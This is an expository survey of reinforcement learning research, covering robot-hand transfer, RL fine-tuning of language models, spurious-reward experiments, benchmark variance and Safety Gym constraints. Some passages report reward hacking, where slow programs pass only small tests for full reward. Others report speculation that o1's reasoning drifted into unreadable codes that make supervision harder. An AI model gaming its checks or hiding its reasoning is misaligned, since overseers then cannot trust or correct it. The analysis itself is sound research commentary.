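### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

Irpan worked in robotics and had to explain to people that Boston Dynamics, the company they all thought of, mostly used classical control. He hoped policies trained in simulators would transfer to real machines. He also suspected that harder training could make learning easier, because a policy that has to handle many variations can't overfit to one of them.

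Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used both ideas at OpenAI in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They trained networks entirely in simulation and ran them on a real five-fingered hand. Their method, automatic domain randomization, varies properties of the simulation and widens the variation as the policy improves, so that the real hand becomes one more variation. OpenAI had solved the cube in simulation in July 2017, but a year later its real robot could manipulate only a plain block.

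The final system solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube*. Reinforcement learning controlled the fingers, while a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn. The hand is evidence that simulation can teach a very difficult physical skill. Tessler cites it as evidence that agents had become robust, but a system that fails four out of five attempts from the hardest scrambles isn't yet robust.

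Walking robots have come further. In 2025, humanoids learned to follow speed commands after 15 minutes of training, which would have surprised most readers of Irpan's essay. They still depend on a good simulator and carefully chosen variations. Without such variations, Raffin and colleagues' SAC policy barely moved the real robot.

### Reinforcement learning as the last step

The most successful of the routes Irpan listed has been to use reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning. The original AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved by reinforcement learning, and he thought this was a good recipe because a faster method does the early learning. AlphaStar also started with human games, and three days of imitating them brought it to the level of a Gold player, a middling rank. This surprised Irpan because small errors in imitation tend to accumulate over a long game.

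Developers now follow this recipe with language models, first training them on large amounts of text and then fine-tuning them with reinforcement learning. In December 2025, Karpathy wrote that training on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of mathematics or code, had become the "de facto new major stage" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The policy-gradient formula shows why the head start matters. If every attempt at a problem earns zero, every attempt is average and the update is zero. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in a million attempts. A batch of 1,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of including a success. If imitation first raises the success rate to 5%, a batch of 64 has a 96% chance. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei says that imitation gets the model to a success rate above zero, and after that it learns best from its own attempts.

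Irpan's condition that the reward be clean still applies. *o1 a technical primer* observes that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 language model that reasons at length before answering, improved greatly over its predecessor where answers are easy to check, but not in creative writing. Andriy Burkov, whom Willison quoted in April 2025, added factual questions that require several searches to the list of suitable domains, and considered a business outside those domains safe from this kind of progress. Developers have responded by building more domains. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) objected that human editors don't need a custom training environment for every subtask, and *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* described a supply chain of companies that build such environments for skills like using a web browser or a spreadsheet.

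Whether this success refutes the essay depends on what counts as reinforcement learning. Timbers doesn't regard RLHF as "true" reinforcement learning, because for him the interesting part is discovering something new from a blank slate, as an Atari agent must. On that view, language models avoid the exploration problem that the cheetah failed to solve, and nobody has solved it in general. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants a better model, but someone with a new robot and no large store of human examples to imitate still faces many of the problems Irpan described.

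Irpan has since come to expect faster progress in AI and to worry more about where it leads. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020), he moved the date by which he gave AI a 50% chance of matching people at almost all economically valuable work from 2050 to 2045, and the date for a 10% chance from 2045 to 2035. By 2024 he was working on an AI safety team. *Late o1 Thoughts* (Irpan, 2024) doesn't mention the 2018 essay but returns to its complaint about rewards. In it he compares two imaginary systems of equal, human-level ability, one trained mostly by supervised learning with a little reinforcement learning at the end, the other mostly by reinforcement learning and search. He guesses, without a calculation, that the first is 5 to 50 times as likely to be aligned, meaning that it pursues what its designers intended. He reasons that RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from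 the supervised model, which keeps the result close to human text, whereas a system trained mostly on reward is only as good as the reward.

Irpan's example is a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two agents negotiated over a set of items. They learned first from human dialogues and then by reinforcement learning against each other, with a reward for the items they won. Nothing in the reward required readable English, so their messages drifted into nonsense, and the researchers changed the training. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down robots with a secret language, which Irpan found laughable at the time. He found it less funny when people noticed stray Chinese and Sanskrit in summaries of o1's reasoning. He speculates that pressure to reason in fewer words pushed the model towards codes that people can't read, which would make its reasoning harder to supervise.

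## Random rewards that raised maths scores: reinforcement learning on language models

Training on verifiable rewards, which Karpathy called a major new stage in 2025, uses a program that checks answers in place of an Atari game's score. Lucky seeds and weak baselines make results hard to trust here too. A new problem is that the model has read much of the internet before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have seen the test.

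### From a checked answer to an update

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms of the pendulum task, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. An episode is one complete answer, rewarded only at the end. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes the usual ways of checking answers. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from a marked place in the text and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs the model's solution on test cases. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

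Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The program checks each answer and assigns its reward.
3. The training code compares each reward with the average of the group.
4. It changes the weights so that the tokens of above-average answers become more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

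Lambert notes that developers may go through the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on written examples takes one or two passes.

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It computes the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. GRPO uses the group's average in place of PPO's value network, and keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

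Suppose a model has to add up all the primes below 20, and its four answers are 77, 58, 78 and 86. Only 77 is right. The others leave out 19, count 1 as a prime and count 9 as a prime, respectively. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so any pointless steps in the correct answer become more probable along with the useful ones.

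A question has no effect on the weights if all four answers are wrong, or all four right, and this can happen often. Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026), in *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, trained a model to call software tools, with eight attempts per request. Only 10% of the groups contained both successes and failures. (Their formula also leaves out the division by $s$, as some other versions do.)

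### Five rewards for the same model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the reward matters. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights, and varied only the reward rule between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the gains after 300 training steps.

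| Which answers got a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any with a final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were ones the model often gave. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to the right answer, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. This can't explain the gains from the random reward, which doesn't depend on the answer. Scores still rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, when the probability of a reward was changed from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1%. At 0% nothing changed, as the formula predicts, because all the rewards in a group were equal.

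The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, made significant gains only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama models gained little or got worse with the uninformative rewards.

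The results also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than any of the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

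### Python that no computer ran

Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation by reading the model's answers. In 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code, although it had no way to run it, and then wrote down what it predicted the output would be. It got 60.9% of these solutions right, but only 28.0% of those in words alone. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the latter, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

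During training with most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain in score came from problems that the model answered in words alone before training and with Python afterwards.

To test whether the correlation was causal, the researchers changed the amount of code directly. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python," the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, which fits the finding that the Llama models never wrote code unprompted. In another test, they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, and the gain disappeared.

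Python doesn't explain all of the gains. The reward for wrong answers worked as well on MATH-500 when it excluded Python, and the reward for correct answers still produced gains. With correct rewards, the share of solutions using code rose at first but then fell, while the solutions in words became more accurate. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards taught the model something beyond a preference for Python.

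### How a coin flip can change a model

Random rewards don't help simply because most of the rewarded answers are correct. If they are, then most of the penalized answers are correct too, and the two effects cancel. The average advantage is zero, so any systematic change must come from another part of the algorithm.

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping caused the gains. With coin-flip rewards and a clipping range of 0.2, upward and downward pushes on a token balance as long as the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8, it removes the downward pushes, so the average push is upward. A token that had a probability of 0.9 under the old policy can't reach a ratio of 1.2, because its new probability would have to be 1.08. Its ratio can still fall below 0.8, where the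 average push raises it again. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both limits. This asymmetry favours whatever the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python.

In a simpler test, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave REINFORCE and GRPO a choice between two actions with equal expected reward. REINFORCE behaved as it should, but GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start.

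The evidence from language models is less clear. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards gave no reliable gain in 650 steps. However, unclipped runs varied so much between seeds that some reached high scores by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, then offered clipping bias as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

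Other researchers dispute the clipping explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable reward checks, reports their objections that the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal and that gains also appear in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them and do less damage.

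A third explanation is that the test had leaked into the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Performance rose steadily with correct rewards, became unstable with random or wrong ones, and collapsed with reversed ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards push the model from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers.

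Leakage is consistent with the weak results on the 2025 exam. It also makes every MATH-500 score for this model hard to interpret, including the gain from correct rewards. But Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in a problem, so it had stored more than a list of answers. It stopped using Python when they retold the problem with a different story. They conjecture that the model had been trained on many worked solutions with code, which would be useful training as well as contamination.

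### One run in sixteen

In the newest replication, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used far more runs than earlier ones. They trained saved stages of OLMo-2 7B, a model from one of the families in which random rewards had failed. They tested it on synthetic arithmetic problems, which makes leakage an unlikely explanation for any gain.

They compared a language model at two stages of training. The first was the end of general training, mostly on web text. The second was shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to use a selected mixture of better and more task-focused data. The model generated a set of answers at each stage, and these answers were given random rewards. Both versions of the model were then trained on both sets, with 16 runs per combination.

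| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | Earlier stage | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier stage | Later stage | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later stage | Earlier stage | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later stage | Later stage | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later stage gained more when both learners were trained on identical answers with identical rewards. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance therefore can't explain the difference between them, though it may help explain why the source of the answers mattered.

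The gap between the best run and the mean is at least as informative. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, but the mean gain over 16 runs was only 4.5, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average. A team that published only its best run would have reported a huge gain. If it had trained the later stage on those answers just once, it would probably have concluded that random rewards do nothing. The rarity of large gains may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw flat results on OLMo2, although their test problems were also different.

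The 80% is a sound claim about one trained network, but it is much weaker evidence about the method, because picking that network out of 16 requires the answer key. Selecting the best run therefore adds information about correct answers that the random rewards don't carry. Mao and colleagues propose random-reward training as a way to measure what a model could attain with further training, and they define this quantity as an expected score, so the means matter more than the best runs.

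In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Of 32 runs trained on these prompts with random rewards, the best rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training evidently made the model better at using what it had already learned, since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics.

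### The score before training

Gains were measured from the model's score before training, so an understated starting score makes the gain look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from official releases or standardized tests. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when measured correctly.

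Shao and colleagues used a baseline score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but a standardized test gave 64.3%. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, which is 21.4 points above the first baseline but only 6.5 above the second. With correct rewards, the gain falls from 29.1 points to 14.2 when measured from the second baseline.

This correction may go too far. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that a better test setup might raise scores after training as much as scores before it. A fair comparison would test both models in the same way. Chandak and colleagues agreed, but to their knowledge the papers' trained models were not public. The reader concluded that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were wrong.

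However, Shao and colleagues' own experiments support the objection to the baseline. Their one-sentence Python prompt produced a score of 64.4%, almost exactly the standardized score. They also report that even irrelevant filler text in the prompt can substantially raise the untrained model's score. If a prompt achieves most of the gain from 300 steps of training, the training may have mainly taught the model how to respond to this test.

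*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes two more ways to inflate a gain. One is to test the trained model with a larger budget than the untrained one. The other is to count only correct answers when training has replaced "I don't know" with confident guesses. Some of those guesses will be right and raise the score, even though the wrong ones may make the model less useful.

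### Thirty questions

Many papers of this period relied on AIME, which has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each question. It will solve nine on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 questions, or 8.4 points. If two identical models each take the exam once, one will beat the other by at least three questions, or 10 points, about half the time. Real exams mix easy and hard questions, which makes the spread somewhat smaller.

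Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The random seeds affected only the choice of words during the test, so each model's 20 scores came from the same trained network. The scores still varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 13 on a 40-question exam. The paper calls this variation a standard deviation, but 15 is probably the gap between high and low scores, because the standard deviation on AIME's 30 questions can't be much above 9 points if the questions are independent.

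Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, also moved scores, by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved AIME scores by up to 8 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten test runs. This removes most of the variation caused by random word choice, but the result still describes one trained network on the same 30 questions.

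They then retested published models under identical conditions. The results were most clearly disappointing for small models that had first learned from solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and had then received reinforcement learning. Their improvements on AIME 2024 all fell within the range of scores that the starting model reached by chance. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains to Qwen2.5-Math models that had not first learned from R1's solutions, but they often still scored lower than versions fine-tuned on written instructions. Scores also dropped markedly on the newer AIME 2025, a sign of overfitting to the older exam.

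### Does the training work?

Correct rewards worked on OLMo2 and on the newly generated arithmetic problems, where uninformative rewards did not, so the audits don't show that verifiable rewards fail in general. A small model trained to copy DeepSeek R1's solutions may also have less left to gain from reinforcement learning, because R1 learned its reasoning partly that way.

Lambert, also a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, acknowledges the old papers on irreproducible results but argues that the field overcame these problems and found valuable applications. He cites R1 and OpenAI's o1, and lists about two dozen reasoning models from 2025, most of them trained with reinforcement learning. Successful products are good evidence that developers can make the training work, but not that any particular comparison in a paper is reliable, because companies can tune, restart and discard runs until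 one succeeds.

Scaling studies provide a different kind of support. Khatri and colleagues (2025) found that performance follows predictable curves as training compute grows. If a recipe depended mainly on luck, early results would not predict later ones. Curves for different recipes or models can end at different levels, so comparisons are still needed.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, show that what is rewarded can affect a model's behaviour in an orderly way. They trained models to write programs and varied only how demanding the tests were. The loosest rule required a program to work only on small inputs, while the strictest required it to pass every test, including those with large inputs on which slow programs fail.

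On hard problems, loose rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, while strict rewards led to more programs with wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed. This trade-off appeared with different random seeds, in models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and when the larger model could use tools. Random rewards could not have produced this trade-off. The result is a mild case of reward hacking, since a slow program can earn a full reward by passing the small tests.

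### Does one variant beat another?

Claims that a new variant of the training is better than an old one need stronger evidence, because the differences are usually smaller. Lu and colleagues measured how much the seed alone matters by training a 26-billion-weight diffusion language model twice with the same recipe, changing only the seed. A diffusion language model fills in and revises many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right.

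Tool use improved over the starting checkpoint by 16.4 points in the first run and 18.2 in the second. The aim for maths was only to avoid a loss. At the fastest of three test settings, the first run's maths score was 1.5 points below the checkpoint's, which was not statistically significant, and the second run's was lower by a statistically significant 4.0 points. At the middle setting, the first run scored 2.1 points below the checkpoint and the second equalled it.

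The two runs differed by similar amounts in both subjects, up to 1.9 points for tool use and up to 2.5 for maths. The tool result held up because the gain was about nine times as large as the difference between seeds, while the maths effect was no larger than that difference. Moving the untrained model to another machine could also change its maths score by 2.1 points. These results don't show that reinforcement learning is reliable for tools and unreliable for maths, since the variation was similar in both and the maths part of the training in this recipe imitated the earlier checkpoint instead of using a verifiable reward.

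Many published improvements between variants are only a few points, and a second run is often expensive. Lambert mentions that one training run for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open reasoning model, took almost four weeks on 220 graphics processors. Establishing a two-point gain takes an estimated 100 or so seeds, which is impractical at this scale. Researchers can test variants on smaller models first, but a ranking at one size may not hold at another.

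The choice of model can also decide the result. Shao and colleagues retested two methods from other teams. One rewards a model for matching its own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on other models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine several surprising claims of this kind in *Mirage or Method?*, including that training only on wrong answers can match more elaborate methods. They attribute the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task.

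Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing every new reward on several model families, with format rewards and random rewards as additional baselines. A random reward is easy to implement and, like a linear policy on MuJoCo, provides a simple baseline that a more elaborate design has to beat.

### New abilities or old ones

Even a real gain may come from the model using abilities it already had. Shao and colleagues lean towards this view for training at the scale open-source projects can afford. The Python results fit it well, because a prompt can make the model use Python but can't give it new knowledge. Gains from random rewards support it even more directly, because those rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

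The gains from random rewards show that a score can rise without new ability, but correct rewards may still add some. One way to check is to compare the trained model's score with the best of many attempts by the untrained model. On the newly generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored above the untrained model's best-of-16 level. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also trained with correct rewards, did not exceed its own.

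Sixteen attempts is an arbitrary limit, though. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries, and is almost certain to solve it in a thousand. Whether the ability counts as new can therefore depend on how many attempts the researcher allows. Going from 1% to 90% is a large improvement for someone who needs the answer on the first try, whether or not the ability is new.

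Mao and colleagues show that a model's score before such training is a poor guide to how much the training can raise it. Two stages of OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of the synthetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one stage and 55% from the other.

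## Safety Gym: what a benchmark score says about a safe agent

Researchers also use benchmark scores to judge whether a training method produces safe agents. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try harmful actions. These hardly matter in a simulator, but they do around people or fragile equipment. In *safe reinforcement learning*, researchers try to limit the harm, most often by setting a maximum amount that the agent may cause.

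### A reward and a limit on cost

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the environment returns two numbers after every action, the usual reward and a *cost*. The cost is typically 1 if something unsafe happened at that step and 0 otherwise. The aim is

$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le d$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $J_r$ the expected sum of rewards in an episode, $J_c$ the expected sum of costs, and $d$ a limit the designer chooses. With $d = 25$, the agent may average at most 25 unsafe steps per episode.

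A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be reckless, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer specifies the requirement directly and the algorithm finds the penalty.

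The *Lagrangian method* finds it by adjusting a penalty weight, $\lambda$, during training:

$$\max_\theta\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)$$

The policy tries to make this expression large, and $\lambda$ moves to make it small. After each batch of episodes, the program sets

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is 25, the agent averages 65 unsafe steps and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The weight rises from 0 to 0.4, so each unsafe step now costs the agent 0.4 points of reward. If the next batch also averages 65, the weight rises to 0.8. Once the average drops below 25, the weight starts to fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes $\lambda$ as a learned price for breaking the constraint. PPO and TRPO need only small changes to use it.

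The penalty weight $\lambda$ adjusts late, though. The policy needs many updates to become more careful, and $\lambda$ keeps rising in the meantime, often past the level required. The agent then becomes overcautious, $\lambda$ falls, and the violations return. To reduce this oscillation, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used a method from control engineering that also adjusts $\lambda$ according to how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast that excess is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the same purpose. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy the best $\lambda$ jumps from one extreme to the other as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost is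 known exactly.

Some safety researchers doubt that constraints help with the harder problem of specifying what an agent should do, because a designer can get the cost function wrong as easily as the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that a program can learn costs from human judgements, as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" will carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular product. Their experiments don't test this last claim.

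### Eighteen tasks, three runs each

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, has 18 constrained tasks built on MuJoCo. A simple sliding robot (Point), a wheeled one (Car) or a four-legged one (Doggo) has to reach a series of places, press buttons or push a box. It should also avoid hazards such as marked danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has two levels, the second with more hazards. The layout changes randomly every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

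Ray and colleagues compared ordinary PPO and TRPO, which ignore the cost, with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO is a specialized version of TRPO that recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update to try to stay within the cost limit throughout training. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, the cost limit was 25, and each method got three runs per task. Values in the table are scaled so that ordinary PPO equals 1. "Excess cost" counts only cost above the limit, and "cost in training" is the average over the whole run.

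| Method | Return | Excess cost at the end | Cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two simple methods nearly met the limit, while CPO's overshoot was more than half that of an algorithm that ignored safety. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Joshua Achiam was first author on that paper and also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, so the new comparison did not come from a rival.

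Ray and colleagues attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO's calculations, and infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than the ones on which CPO had succeeded. The Lagrangian versions also rely on approximations, but if an error leaves the cost too high, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost comes down, whereas CPO starts its calculation afresh and can repeat the error. This explanation is plausible, but Ray and colleagues didn't isolate the errors in an experiment. They also tuned the hyperparameters by hand and left out a component of the original CPO system that predicted failures.

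The returns make the Lagrangian results less impressive. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk there. A robot that goes nowhere easily stays within a safety limit. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that keeps the limit above every agent that breaks it, so a nearly useless robot ranks above a capable one that averages 26 unsafe steps. This is reasonable if the limit is a true requirement, but a reader who sees only the costs could conclude that the method taught a four-legged robot to walk safely.

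### The same algorithm, safe in one program and unsafe in another

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. It also compared its implementations with older ones and found that the same algorithm can have very different costs in different implementations, as Henderson and colleagues had found for returns. On a task in which Humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, whether TRPO-Lagrangian counts as safe depends on the implementation. The paper's own version had a cost of 2.38 times the permitted amount. The version from another public library had a cost of 0.79 times that amount, at almost the same return. OpenAI's version had a cost of only 0.01 times that amount, but its return was just 5% of PPO's.

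On four navigation tasks, CPO averaged about 2.8 times the permitted cost in OpenAI's code and 1.5 times in the new version. OpenAI's code may therefore explain part of CPO's poor result in 2019. But the new version also earned lower returns on all four tasks, so it may simply be more cautious.

In Ji and colleagues' main results, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each did so on eight. Only PPO-Lagrangian, then, repeated the advantage over CPO that both Lagrangian methods had shown in the 2019 test. The two tests differed, however, because Ji and colleagues had adjusted the robots, added new ones and used only the easier level for these 20 tasks.

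The evidence on Stooke and colleagues' improved controller is mixed too. Ji and colleagues report that it spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did. But at the end of training it met the limit on only nine of the 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on 14. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between this controller and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

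Newer benchmarks use more runs. *CRAX* runs simulations up to 200 times faster than similar safety benchmarks, and tests seven safe methods on eight tasks with ten seeds each. No method was best across the tasks, so which method looks safest can still depend on the choice of task. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses between three and ten seeds for its driving tasks, and warns that runs with identical settings can diverge substantially on FormulaOne, another of its benchmarks. The paper's driving tests use the same pool of scenarios as training, so they don't measure safety on unfamiliar roads.

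### What an average cost leaves out

An agent that spends 25 steps of every episode in a danger zone has an average cost of 25. So does an agent that stays safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the other one in the danger zone. The constraint treats them as equally safe. In Safety Gym's standard setting, it also treats brushing against a vase and hitting a moving object as equally bad, because each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, whatever happened.

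*Saute RL* shows how far an average can be from the worst episodes. On a task with the Car robot, it reports the mean, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of the cost. One method had a mean of 1.02 and a 90th percentile of 0, but its 99th percentile was 39. The paper's own method did much better, with a mean of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of 0. But costs can't be negative, so all of that 0.22 must come from at most 1% of the recorded values, and those values must average at least 22.

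Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints, which limit the probability of a very costly episode, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in each state. These are less common in practice. *CRAX* formally requires the expected cost to stay below the limit from every starting state, but it evaluates a trained policy by its average cost over 128 test episodes, so low costs from easy starts can offset high costs from dangerous ones.

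Averaging over runs can hide failures in the same way. Three runs with costs of 0, 10 and 60 average about 23, which is below the limit even though one agent is far above it. Ray and colleagues avoid this by calculating the excess for each run before averaging, so a very safe run can't offset an unsafe one. Tables that compare the mean cost with the limit, like those in *Safety-Gymnasium*, can still hide an unsafe run. Tanaka and Mahmood name safety as one reason to report the spread between runs, because a failed run on a real machine may do damage as well as waste time.

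Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues write that all their safe algorithms kept the average cost within the limit on the speed-limit tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's mean cost over the six tasks is 0.98 times the limit, but its cost on the Humanoid task is 2.38 times the limit.

Most benchmark studies score only the finished policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes, and so ignore harm done during training. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost per step over all of training. A limit of 25 in 1,000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met this standard could still include 250,000 unsafe steps. The rate is an average, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't distinguish steady behaviour from large swings.

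OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them, but the methods in the paper can't do this. Ray and colleagues explain that algorithms of this kind learn only from recent experience and have no model of the world, so they must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

### No failures in five runs

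Reporting failures separately would solve some of these problems, but a team that sees none may still have too few runs to rule them out. Suppose each independent training run has a probability $p$ of producing an unsafe agent. The probability that $n$ runs all produce safe ones is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

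If the true failure rate were any higher, a series of $n$ safe runs would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Safe runs, with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an agent has no failures in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 at that confidence level therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

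The 45% for five runs is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be zero, and a researcher may have other reasons to think it is low, such as a proof or experience with similar tasks, but five safe runs can't establish this by themselves. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims at hard constraints, where the agent should incur no cost at all, and its instructions for large-scale benchmarking use five seeds. Even if all five runs produced a perfectly safe agent, they would leave open a failure rate of up to 45%.

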